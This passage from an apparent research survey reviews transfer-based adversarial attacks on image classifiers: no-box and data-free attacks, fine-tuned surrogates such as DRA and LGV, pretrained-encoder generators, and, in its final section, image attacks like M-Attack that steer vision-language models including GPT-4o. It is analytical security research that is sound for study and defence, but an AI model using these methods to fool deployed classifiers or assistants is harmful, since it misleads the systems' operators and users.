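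In their first experiment, Bose and colleagues divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 into separate sets of 10,000 pictures, then trained a surrogate and victims with the same architecture on different sets. On MNIST, AEG and DIM (the iterative attack with random resizing) both succeeded on 89.5% of pictures. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, AEG reached 87.0%, DIM 84.0% and MI-FGSM 56.8%. An attacker who already uses DIM would therefore gain little from AEG in this setting.

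AEG has a much larger lead when the architectures differ. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-18 as the victim, it causes an error rate of 96.1%, compared with 64.5% for DIM. But the attacker in that experiment has the victim's own training data. Bose and colleagues still call the setting no-box because their definition sets a minimum similarity between the attacker's and victim's datasets but no maximum. Under the usual definition, only the first experiment is no-box.

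"Adversarial Example Games" does not test its attack, AEG, on ImageNet and describes scaling it up as a major challenge. AEG also had little effect on a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, raising its error rate from 12.9% to 21.6%.

### An attack that claims to need no data

Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) dropped the reference dataset as well in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*. They assume that the attacker knows neither the victim's classes nor what kind of pictures it was trained on. They also assume that the victim's developers fine-tuned a public ImageNet model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. Each of the victim's class scores should then be roughly a weighted sum of the original model's thousand scores, even if the new classes have nothing to do with ImageNet's. Disturbing the original scores should therefore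 disturb the new ones too.

Let t be one of the public model's scores for the clean picture and t′ the same score for the altered picture. The attack maximises the sum over all scores of

(|t| · t / t′)².

This value grows as the altered scores shrink towards zero, and the largest clean scores affect it most. Halving a score of 10 gives 20² = 400, while halving a score of 1 gives 2² = 4. The attack needs no label and takes ten steps.

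Huan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, on Caltech-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and on a private collection of documents and photographs from insurance claims about cosmetics. With a budget of 10, they fooled victims on an average of 25.9% of pictures when they used the public model the victim was fine-tuned from, and 15.0% when they used a public model with a different architecture.

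The victims already misclassified 11.6% of clean pictures on average. The rates for the weaker attacks in the same tests are just above the victims' clean error rates, which suggests that all the reported attack rates include mistakes the victims would have made anyway. If so, the attack adds about 14 points when the attacker has the victim's starting model and about 3 when they don't.

The attack therefore needs none of the victim's data, as claimed, but most of its effect depends on having the victim's starting weights. Huan and colleagues define a realistic black-box attacker as one who doesn't know the victim's structure or parameters. Only the 15.0% result meets that definition, and they label the stronger result "white-box" themselves.

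### Tiled circles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, reserve the term "no-box" for attacks that use no model and no data, and describe the attack by Li and colleagues as no-box only in a loose sense. Their own attack, HIT, doesn't compute any gradients:

1. Draw 12 concentric circles with ordinary plotting software, shrink the drawing and tile it in a 6-by-6 grid.
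2. Blur the picture to remove its fine detail.
3. Blur the tiled circles and subtract the result from the unblurred version, which leaves only the fine detail of the circles.
4. Add this detail to the blurred picture and clip the result to the budget.

If p is the tiled pattern and B means blurring, the altered picture is

x′ = clip(B(x) + λ · (p − B(p))),

with λ set to 1. The early layers of an image classifier respond mostly to edges and textures. HIT weakens the ones that belong to the object and adds many that don't.

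HIT uses no surrogate, so it isn't a transfer attack, but it provides a baseline that transfer attacks should be able to beat. At a budget of 25.5, it fools ten undefended ImageNet classifiers on 98.1% of pictures on average, compared with 68.7% for the best attack by Li and colleagues on eight classifiers. At a budget of 16, HIT reaches 88.7%, while MI-FGSM with a ResNet-152 surrogate trained on the victims' dataset reaches 63.8% on the other models. An attack combining momentum, random resizing and patch-wise perturbations reaches 88.8% with the same surrogate, but only 65.3% with Inception-v3. All these iterative attacks date from 2020 or earlier.

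HIT runs without a model or data, but Zhang and colleagues used both to design it. They measured success on the same ten classifiers that they later reported as victims to compare circles with squares and rhombuses, and to test different numbers of circles and tiles. An attacker who fits their definition couldn't have made these comparisons. Choosing the numbers of circles and tiles this way probably had little effect on the results, since success levels off above eight circles and a 4-by-4 grid.

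Classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft are a fairer test because they were not used in these comparisons. At a budget of 10, HIT fools them on 38.9% of pictures. BIA, the ImageNet-trained generator described earlier, reaches 35.5% with a VGG-19 surrogate and 48.1% with ResNet-152. HIT's fixed pattern can therefore do as well as a trained generator with a poorly chosen surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged the tiles against defended models, which assumes the attacker knows about the defence. HIT then fools three models hardened by one type of adversarial training on 48% to 62% of pictures. It fools three more robust models on 14% to 21%, only about 5 to 6 points above their error rates on clean pictures.

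An attack that fools undefended ImageNet classifiers on 80% of pictures with a budget of 16 hasn't necessarily learned anything useful from its surrogate, since tiled circles fool them more often.

### DUMB

While trying to attack commercial services through their public interfaces, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) realised that they did not know which data to train a surrogate on. They then built a test, described in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, to measure how much it matters when the surrogate and victim differ in dataset source, model architecture, or the balance of classes in the training data. The letters of DUMB come from these three differences.

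The test has three two-class tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of 10,000 pictures through Google and another through Bing, removing duplicates and checking the pictures by hand. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each set at four levels of balance, from equal classes to a 20/80 split, which gave 24 models per task. They used every model as a surrogate against all 24, with seven standard attacks, and also tried six simple edits such as blurring or covering part of the picture with a black box. They ran 12,960 tests.

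Architecture mattered most. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the victim shared an architecture, even if they were trained on pictures from different search engines. Attacks had little success when the architectures differed, and this was mostly where the simple edits beat the standard attacks. They did so in about 24% of comparisons on bicycles and cats and 30% on people.

Class balance also had a strong effect, which depended on the class the attacker wanted to disguise. When only a fifth of the training pictures were of the minority class, altered pictures of that class fooled the victim easily, probably because a model trained on such data already tends to predict the majority class. Disguising a majority picture as a minority one was very hard. Alecci and colleagues point out that this favours attackers in security, where the harmful class, such as malware, is often rare.

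Their evidence on the source of the images is weaker. They compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the other direction, found a difference, and concluded that collecting one's own data may reduce transfer. But the surrogate and victim had different sources in both cases, so the comparison shows that the direction matters and can't measure the effect of a mismatch.

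TIM, which smooths the gradient, was the strongest of the seven attacks in most cases and the only one designed for transfer. In the CIFAR-10 test by Bose and colleagues, it was by far the weakest, at 9.1%. Image size may be one reason. TIM's usual filter is 15 pixels wide, nearly half the width of a CIFAR-10 image but a twentieth that of the 300-pixel images Alecci and colleagues used.

### Which mismatch costs the attacker most

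The experiments by Bose and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the effects of changing the training images and changing the architecture. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The middle column is the average over VGG-16, Wide ResNet, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3.

| Attack | Same images, same architecture | Same images, other architectures | Separate images, same architecture |
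|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 74.6% | 66.9% | 56.8% |
| SGM | 79.5% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| DIM | 90.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| AEG | 97.1% | 88.9% | 87.0% |

MI-FGSM and SGM lose 18 to 19 points with separate training images and 8 to 10 with a different architecture. For DIM and AEG, the two losses are closer, at 6 to 10 points each. The table probably overstates the loss from separate images, because the models in the last column trained on smaller sets of at most 10,000 images, and the first two columns include the victims' ordinary mistakes, about 7% to 13% on clean images.

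Even so, this conflicts with the result of Alecci and colleagues, who found most attacks nearly useless against a different architecture. Their training method may explain the difference. They fine-tuned existing networks, and if they began with the published weights for each architecture, as developers usually do, their models with the same architecture also shared starting weights. Their "architecture" effect would then include the effect of shared starting weights, which Huan and colleagues found to be large. Bose and colleagues appear to have trained their classifiers from random weights, so their models did not share starting weights. Nobody in these studies compared fine-tuned victims with victims of the same architecture trained from random weights, which would settle the question.

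In these studies, "different data" means another part of the same dataset or pictures of the same things from another search engine. The largest known loss, roughly 44 to 53 points, comes from a greater mismatch, in the test by Naseer and colleagues with an X-ray surrogate. This suggests that the attack loses far more when the surrogate was never trained on the victim's kind of picture than when it was trained on different examples of that kind.

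The effect of not knowing the victim's classes is harder to rank, because only Richards and colleagues varied the classes, and the direction of the effect differed between datasets.

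## 2020 to 2025: Surrogates trained for the attack

The iterative attacks of 2017 to 2026 mostly leave the surrogate's weights unchanged, so an attacker can download a classifier and use it immediately. Some researchers instead train the surrogate further before attacking, to make its gradients more useful against other models. This training makes the surrogate a worse classifier. With this extra step, an optimisation-based attack also needs a labelled dataset, and researchers have nearly always used the one the victim models were trained on.

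### DRA

Classifiers trained on the same data tend to agree on images that resemble it and do badly on images that don't. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that moving an image away from the typical appearance of its class should therefore fool all of these classifiers. A targeted attack would move the image towards the typical appearance of the target class.

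Let p(x | y) be how common a picture x is among pictures of class y. The gradient of log p(x | y) points towards more typical members of the class, but nobody knows p(x | y). An ordinary attack follows the gradient of log p_θ(y | x), the surrogate's log-probability for the label, and ordinary training doesn't make the two gradients agree. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate to reduce the average of

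‖∇ log p_θ(y | x) − ∇ log p(x | y)‖².

Integration by parts removes the unknown gradient. Apart from a constant, the average equals the average of

‖∇ log p_θ(y | x)‖² + 2 · tr(H),

where H is the table of second derivatives of log p_θ(y | x) with respect to the pixels, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal. The attacker can compute both terms from the surrogate and the training pictures.

If pictures had only one pixel, and the pixel values of a class followed a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the true gradient at x would be −x. For a surrogate whose gradient is −ax, the first term averages a² and the second is −2a. Their sum, a² − 2a, is lowest at a = 1, so the attacker finds the true gradient without using the formula for the bell curve.

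Computing tr(H) exactly would take a number of backward passes proportional to the number of pixel values. Zhu and colleagues estimate it from one random vector per image, which takes only a few passes. They multiply the new loss by 6 and add it to the ordinary classification loss.

They fine-tune for 20 passes over ImageNet's training set, which their surrogates and most of their victim models had already learned from. For ResNet-50, each pass takes eight hours on one graphics card, or 160 hours in total. Even at one gradient per picture in each pass, the fine-tuning takes 25.6 million gradients, as many as OPS at its heaviest setting would use on about 2,800 pictures. However, the attacker can then reuse the surrogate for every picture and target class.

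The attack itself is plain PGD. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the success rates were:

| Victim | Untargeted, PGD | Untargeted, DRA | Targeted, logit attack | Targeted, TTP | Targeted, DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 53.0% | 98.3% | 70.8% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.6% | 99.6% | 57.8% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 20.9% | 95.6% | 15.5% | 46.5% | 75.9% |
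| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 1 | 2.9% | 63.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 24.2% |

Better search methods add little once the surrogate has been fine-tuned. On VGG-19, random resizing raises the untargeted success rate from 53.0% to 75.1% with an ordinary surrogate, but only from 98.3% to 98.9% with DRA's fine-tuned surrogate. Momentum slightly lowers the rate with DRA's surrogate, to 96.4%.

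Bayes' rule suggests why fine-tuning makes the surrogate less accurate. It gives

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(x).

A perfect classifier's gradient would contain only the first term on the right. DRA trains the surrogate's gradient to also include the second term, which describes what images look like in general and doesn't help tell classes apart.

Zhu and colleagues also found that perturbations from different DRA surrogates are more alike than those from ordinary surrogates. This shows that fine-tuning makes surrogates resemble each other, but it doesn't show that they resemble an ordinary victim model. The success rates are better evidence of resemblance to the victim.

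They then attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose training data is unknown, with 500 pictures. The correct label was missing from its answers for 86.6% of DRA's untargeted pictures and 50.6% of PGD's. The target label appeared for 48.6% of DRA's targeted pictures and 19.4% of the logit attack's.

### LGV

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, get many surrogates from one by continuing its training. The name stands for "large geometric vicinity", because the new surrogates lie in a wide region around the original weights. The attacker:

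1. starts from a trained classifier;
2. trains it for ten more passes over the training set, with a constant, high learning rate that keeps the weights moving instead of letting them settle;
3. saves the weights four times per pass, which gives 40 versions of the classifier;
4. runs I-FGSM and computes each round's gradient on a different version, chosen at random.

Each round still needs only one gradient, so the attack takes no more computation per picture than ordinary I-FGSM. Step 2 uses the ordinary classification loss as its objective, computed on ImageNet's training set when the surrogate and victims are ImageNet classifiers.

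Gubri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate and ran 50 rounds with a budget of only 4. The table averages their success rates over eight ImageNet victim models, one of which is a separately trained ResNet-50.

| Surrogate | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.1% |
| The same, with random noise added to its weights | 31.4% |
| One network with the average of the 40 LGV weights | 50.3% |
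| All 40 LGV versions | 70.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, with momentum and random resizing | 53.7% |
| All 40 LGV versions, with momentum and random resizing | 81.6% |

Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights gives about 8 of the 48 points that LGV adds. The other 40 depend on where further training moves the weights. Adding noise needs no labels, although Gubri and colleagues passed a tenth of the training images through the network to recalibrate its normalisation layers.

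Those movements are partly interchangeable between networks. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second network, took the differences between its saved weights and their average, halved them, and added them to a network that hadn't had the extra training. This beat adding random noise by an average of 10 points. Both networks had the same architecture and dataset, so the test can't show whether the architecture or the dataset makes the movements useful.

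Gubri and colleagues explain LGV's success partly by flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change. The largest curvature of the loss is 558 for the original network, 168 for a single LGV version and 30 for the network with averaged weights. Single versions are flatter than the original but transfer less well than the averaged network or the full set, so the researchers conclude that flatness isn't enough. Like DRA, LGV lowers accuracy on clean pictures, from 76.1% for the original network to 70.8% for the 40 versions together.

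### MBA and the 2026 scores

The More Bayesian Attack (MBA), from *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), chooses its versions of the surrogate by probability. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Bayesian statistics assigns each setting w a probability given the data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

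MBA estimates this distribution in a single fine-tuning run, draws several sets of weights from it, and alters the picture to maximise their average loss. The distribution depends on the training set D, so the attacker needs training data here too, normally ImageNet for an ImageNet surrogate. LGV is a rougher version of the same idea, because training with a constant learning rate also draws weights from approximately this distribution under some assumptions.

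Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 86.4% for DRA, 74.1% for MBA and 58.8% for LGV in their 2026 test. These aren't directly comparable, because DRA uses only ResNet-50 as its surrogate, while the caption for the MBA and LGV results lists four convolutional networks. That caption may be wrong, since LGV fools Inception-v3, supposedly one of its surrogates, on only 80.6% of pictures, while the basic four-model ensemble fools it on 99.5%.

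The comparison is fairer without the four convolutional networks, so the fifth column below averages only the other nine victims (four transformers and five defences). The table also includes two other attacks that change the surrogate's weights. Model Alignment (MA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its predictions match those of a second, independently trained model, and Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) adjusts the weights using the adversarial examples.

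| Attack | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Randomised smoothing | Nine victims | All 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, unchanged surrogate | 14.5% | 40.6% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 44.6% | 32.7% | 44.4% | 58.8% |
| Basic ensemble of four | 32.2% | 43.4% | 31.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| MA | 38.4% | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.6% | 66.1% |
| MBA | 53.7% | 48.6% | 36.7% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
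| AWT | 60.0% | 50.5% | 44.9% | 66.7% | 74.4% |
| DRA | 75.3% | 70.8% | 85.7% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| OPS, unchanged surrogate | 90.6% | 60.9% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 91.2% |

LGV does worse than attacking four downloaded classifiers. This may be partly because an untargeted attack in this test runs for ten rounds, so it uses only ten of LGV's 40 versions.

OPS has a higher average than DRA and needs no training set. But DRA has the highest untargeted success rates of all the attacks tested against the adversarially trained model and randomised smoothing, two defences that resist most other attacks.

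### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training is a defence, but it can also improve a surrogate. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that surrogates trained to resist very small perturbations produced much more transferable targeted examples than ordinary ones, even when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target a transformer. As the training perturbations grow, the surrogate becomes more robust but eventually less useful to the attacker.

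*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, explains this as a trade-off between two properties of the surrogate:

- Smoothness is how slowly the surrogate's gradient changes as the picture changes. A smooth surrogate has fewer sharp peaks.
- Gradient similarity is the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's.

Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but makes its gradients less similar to those of ordinary victim models. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss in similarity when the training budget is small, but not when it is large.

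The paper proposes that similarity falls because the surrogate and the victim learn from different data. Even when both models start from the same dataset, a robust surrogate learns from altered pictures, while an ordinary victim learns from clean ones. The paper therefore recommends making the surrogate smoother without altering its training pictures, by penalising large gradients with respect to the input and seeking flat minima of the training loss.

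DRA's loss already contains such a penalty in its first term, ‖∇ log p_θ(y | x)‖², which is the squared size of the cross-entropy gradient on clean training images. Fine-tuning may therefore make the surrogate slightly robust as a side effect, which would be consistent with DRA's success against both ordinary and adversarially trained victims. Measuring how well the fine-tuned surrogate resists small perturbations would test this.

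### Non-robust features

The 2019 theory of Ilyas and colleagues explains why two models should have similar gradients, which the trade-off does not. Models that learn from the same dataset tend to pick up the same predictive but fragile patterns, known as non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering training pictures until a network assigned them a different class, then relabelling them with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, all the altered pictures looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the class in real pictures.

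On this theory, slight robustness helps because it removes the most fragile features, which a perturbation far below the attacker's budget can reverse. The surrogate then relies on sturdier features, many of which ordinary victims also use, and an attack with a budget of 16 has to change these. A strongly robust surrogate uses few non-robust features, so its gradient contains little information about the ones an ordinary victim depends on.

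The theory also predicts that transfer weakens when the surrogate and the victim learn from different kinds of data, as it did with the X-ray surrogate of 2019. But under the theory the two models don't need to train on the same images, because separate samples from one source contain the same patterns.

### Defended surrogates

If robust and ordinary models rely on different features, an attacker should choose a surrogate of the same type as the victim. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this with nine attacks and 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, first posted in November 2025. Their defended models come from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

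The table gives the victims' average error rates under VNI-FGSM, one of the variance-tuning attacks. The defended surrogate is the one of median robustness.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none (clean pictures) | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | none (clean pictures) | 24.2% | 28.3% |
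| ImageNet | ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Attacks work better on both datasets when the surrogate and victim are either both defended or both ordinary, but using a defended surrogate against an ordinary victim weakens the attack far more than the reverse mismatch. This is consistent with the results on slight robustness, because the defended surrogates here come from serious attempts at defence.

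Fenaux and colleagues then compared an attacker who can use only ordinary surrogates with one who can also use defended ones. They modelled this as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a surrogate, and the developer decides whether to defend the victim. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raises defended victims' error rate by 4.61 points over their error rate on clean images. With a defended surrogate, the increase is 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as large. On ImageNet, the expected increase is about 7.9 points instead of 3.7, or 2.15 times as large.

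Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier tests, which used only ordinary surrogates, severely underestimated the threat to defended models. This criticism applies to most of the results described so far. But the multiples are large partly because the original accuracy losses were small. Under the stronger attack, defended CIFAR-10 classifiers still label about 70% of images correctly.

Whether the surrogate was defended mattered more than how robust it was. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, from the least to the most robust, to attack other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between surrogate robustness and attack success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the two are unrelated, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

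### Extra data or robustness

In the main ImageNet experiments, DRA and LGV both reuse the surrogate's original training set, so their gains can't come from additional images. DRA's gains come from a new objective, and LGV's come from a new learning rate and the saved weights.

Fenaux and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that robustness matters, because their surrogates and victims share a benchmark dataset and differ mainly in training. Robust surrogates did much better than ordinary ones against defended victims, but much worse against ordinary victims. Robustness alone therefore can't explain DRA's advantage over ordinary surrogates on VGG-19 or Inception-v3, unless the surrogates are only slightly robust, as in the work by Springer and colleagues.

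LGV shows that a surrogate can improve without any robust training. It also seems to undo a surrogate's defence. When Fenaux and colleagues started LGV from three defended surrogates on CIFAR-10, it caused error rates of 52% to 95% on ordinary victims, while no other attack from those surrogates exceeded 33%. They suggest that LGV's further training, which includes no adversarial examples, makes the surrogate less robust. LGV did worse against defended victims. Starting from the most robust surrogate, it caused an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 27.8% for VNI-FGSM.

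AWT tunes the surrogate on the adversarial examples instead of a training set. In the 2026 test, its average matches MBA's and beats LGV's, so an attacker can gain a lot by changing the surrogate's weights, even without extra data. DRA scores 12 points more than AWT, but their objectives also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the training set.

To measure that, researchers would have to fine-tune two copies of the same surrogate with DRA's loss, one on the victim's dataset and the other on labelled images from another source, and attack the same victims with both. If the gains depend on features specific to the victim's dataset, the second copy should do worse. If they come mainly from smoother gradients, the two should perform about equally, and DRA would also be useful to an attacker who can't obtain the victim's data.

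## 2023 to 2026: Pretrained encoders and image generators in both kinds of attack

An attacker who can't obtain the victim's dataset can download a network trained on similar pictures. Since 2021, developers have published image encoders trained on very large collections, some gathered from the web. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gives similar pictures similar embeddings. An encoder can serve as a surrogate because an attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through a classifier.

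One such encoder belongs to CLIP, which CGNC uses to describe target classes. Training on 400 million captioned pictures adjusted CLIP's image and text encoders so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, note that a large version of CLIP reaches 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP reaches 60.2% and the ResNet-101 reaches 25.2%.

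An attacker who uses CLIP doesn't have to collect the victim's data, but the attack may still depend on it. CLIP's training images and ImageNet's photographs both came from the web, so CLIP's training set may contain many of ImageNet's photographs. OpenAI, which built CLIP, never published that set, so an attacker can't check, and the overlap is unknown on the scale that Suya and colleagues use. Even if the two sets share no photographs, CLIP's accuracy shows that it has learned features that separate ImageNet's classes. An attack that uses CLIP against an ImageNet classifier is therefore much closer to the usual ImageNet experiments than to the X-ray experiment of 2019.

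### CLIP as a guide for a generator

PDCL-Attack, the method of Yang, Jeong and Yoon, adds CLIP to a generator much like BIA, the ImageNet-trained generator that attacks classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. The attacker:

1. replaces the words "a photo of a" with 16 learned vectors, fitted on 16 labelled ImageNet pictures per class so that CLIP classifies them better;
2. passes ImageNet pictures through the generator and clips the results to the budget;
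3. feeds the altered pictures to a VGG-16 surrogate and to CLIP's image encoder;
4. updates the generator's weights to lower the loss below.

The loss for one picture is

cos(f(x′), f(x)) + ‖c′ − w‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖c′ − t‖)².

The first term is BIA's loss, where f denotes the features at a middle layer of VGG-16. In the other terms, c′, t and w are CLIP's embeddings of the altered picture, the correct label and a wrong label. To choose the wrong label, the attacker draws 16 classes at random and takes the one least like the clean picture. The second term pulls the altered picture towards this unrelated class, and the third pushes it away from the correct class.

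The third term may rarely have any effect. All the embeddings have length 1, so the distance between c′ and t is below 1 only when their cosine is above 0.5. CLIP usually gives even a matching picture and caption a cosine of around 0.3. Most of the benefit probably comes from the pull towards the wrong class, although the published tests don't separate the effects of the two terms.

The table gives the victims' average accuracy after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The surrogate is VGG-16 and the budget is 10. GAMA is a generator from 2022 that also uses CLIP.

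| Attack | Uses CLIP | Nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers | Eight ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8% | 75.6% |
| Relativistic attack | no | 69.9% | 49.9% |
| LTP | no | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| BIA | no | 51.1% | 42.9% |
| GAMA | yes | 48.6% | 40.9% |
| PDCL-Attack, fixed phrase | yes | 46.7% | 40.4% |
| PDCL-Attack, learned vectors | yes | 43.9% | 38.6% |

CLIP and the learned vectors together improve on BIA by 7 points on the specialised classifiers and 4 on the ImageNet ones. On the specialised classifiers, the gain averages 13 points against the three ResNet-50 victims and 4 against the other six. BIA also did best against ResNet-50.

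PDCL-Attack does not improve most against vision transformers, even though CLIP's image encoder in these tests is one. An ImageNet transformer of the same design is 79.6% accurate on clean pictures, 67.1% under BIA and 65.5% under PDCL-Attack. The attack also weakens quickly with a smaller perturbation budget. Reducing the budget from 10 to 6 leaves the specialised classifiers 72.1% accurate.

PDCL-Attack needs more data than BIA because it uses ImageNet's class labels as well as its images. Training takes about 33 hours, compared with 12 for BIA. PDCL-Attack uses CLIP alongside the ImageNet surrogate, so its results don't show how well a generator would transfer with CLIP as its only surrogate.

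### DINO and MAE

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator using two encoders that learn without labels, in place of a labelled surrogate. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO to capture overall shapes and MAE to capture local textures, so a perturbation that disrupts both should affect more kinds of victim model.

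The DSVA attack takes its features from inside the transformer's attention mechanism. For each patch of the picture, a transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the patch's query with the keys of all patches to set how much of each value to use. Attacking the keys in DINO and the queries in MAE worked best, while attacking the output of the whole layer, as earlier feature attacks had done, worked worst.

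For each encoder, the generator minimises

cos(S · F(x), S · F(x′)),

where F stands for the keys or queries in the second-to-last layer. S is a map of how much attention the encoder pays to each patch of the clean picture, so patches that contain the object count more. The final loss is the average of the DINO and MAE losses.

Wu and colleagues trained the generator for one pass over ImageNet and compared it with other attacks at a budget of 10. The averages below cover twelve ordinary ImageNet models (six convolutional networks, five transformers and one that is neither) and six models trained on adversarial examples.

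| Attack | Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ViT | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| BIA | ViT | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| Relativistic attack | DenseNet-169 | 64.3% | 49.3% |
| Relativistic attack | ViT | 75.6% | 61.1% |
| DSVA | DINO | 65.1% | 63.1% |
| DSVA | MAE | 66.4% | 46.3% |
| DSVA | DINO and MAE | 79.5% | 73.3% |

When the relativistic attack of 2019 uses a transformer trained with labels, it comes within 4 points of DSVA on ordinary victims and beats both single-encoder versions of DSVA. Much of DSVA's lead over older generators therefore seems to come from using a transformer instead of a convolutional surrogate, and from using two surrogates. Learning without labels does help DSVA, since its loss worked worse on every victim with features from a labelled transformer. DSVA has a clearer lead of 12 points on adversarially trained models.

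DSVA averages 58.5% in the 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, well below LTP's 75.1%. It has the highest rate of any trained generator on ViT (56.3%) and on the defence DiffPure (46.9%), but only 53.1% on Swin, where LTP reaches 94.1%. The defence NRP limits DSVA to 15.3%. On the five victim architectures that appear in both papers, DSVA averages 80% in its own paper and 70% in the 2026 test, even though the later test allows a larger budget. Differences in the victims' weights or in the trained generator could explain the drop.

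The DINO and MAE surrogates in these experiments were both trained on ImageNet, not on web-scale data. Wu and colleagues avoided the newer DINOv2 because it learned from a far larger dataset, which would have made the comparison unfair. The attacker therefore still has the victims' training images, but DSVA shows that the attack doesn't need their labels, as LTP's loss had already suggested.

### Vision-language models as victims

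A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in free text. It has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have had to redefine what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the answer fails to identify the picture's subject. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually picks a second picture, and the attack succeeds if the answer describes that one.

Both kinds of transfer attack can also be used against vision-language models. The surrogate is an image encoder, and the attacker alters a picture to bring its embedding close to that of a target picture. If the victim's image encoder has learned similar features, the language model then receives input similar to what the target picture would produce.

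*AnyAttack* (2024) introduced a generator for this purpose. Its pretraining needs no labels, because every picture can serve as a target:

1. A frozen encoder turns a picture from a large collection into an embedding.
2. A decoder, which is the generator, turns this embedding into a perturbation.
3. The perturbation goes onto a different, randomly chosen picture.
4. The same encoder embeds the result, and the loss rewards the decoder for bringing that embedding closer to the first picture's.

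This decoder learns to handle any target picture, whereas TTP needs a new generator for each target class. The attacker then fine-tunes the decoder on a smaller dataset for a specific task and adds more encoders as surrogates to improve transfer. According to *VisInject* (2026), which reuses AnyAttack's published weights, the frozen encoder is CLIP's and the version it used was trained on COCO, a public set of captioned photographs. *VisInject* also notes that "targeted" here means aiming at the content of a picture, and that the decoder has no means of making the victim produce a chosen sentence.

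M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), searches for each perturbation separately. In every round it crops the picture, compares the crop's embedding with the target's on several encoders, and adjusts the pixels to bring the embeddings closer. Matching crops puts recognisable details of the target into local regions, whereas earlier attacks spread their perturbations evenly over the picture and matched only a vague overall meaning. The paper reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which were among OpenAI's strongest models in March 2025. Tests that removed either the cropping or the ensemble of encoders showed that the two together add more than the sum of their separate gains.

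*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that, in this procedure, two crops that overlap almost completely can produce gradients at nearly right angles, so successive rounds change the image in unrelated directions. The revised attack, M-Attack-V2, combines gradients from several crops and accumulates the signals that recur across rounds. It also uses additional pictures related to the target, and surrogate encoders that divide pictures into patches differently.

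Combining crops helps because averaging their gradients shrinks the parts they don't share. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part common to all crops and a part specific to one crop, and two single gradients have a cosine of 0.05. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging ten crops leaves the common part intact and divides the squared size of the rest by ten. The cosine between two such averages is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 0.34. Variance tuning and OPS rely on the same effect when they average gradients on an ordinary classifier.

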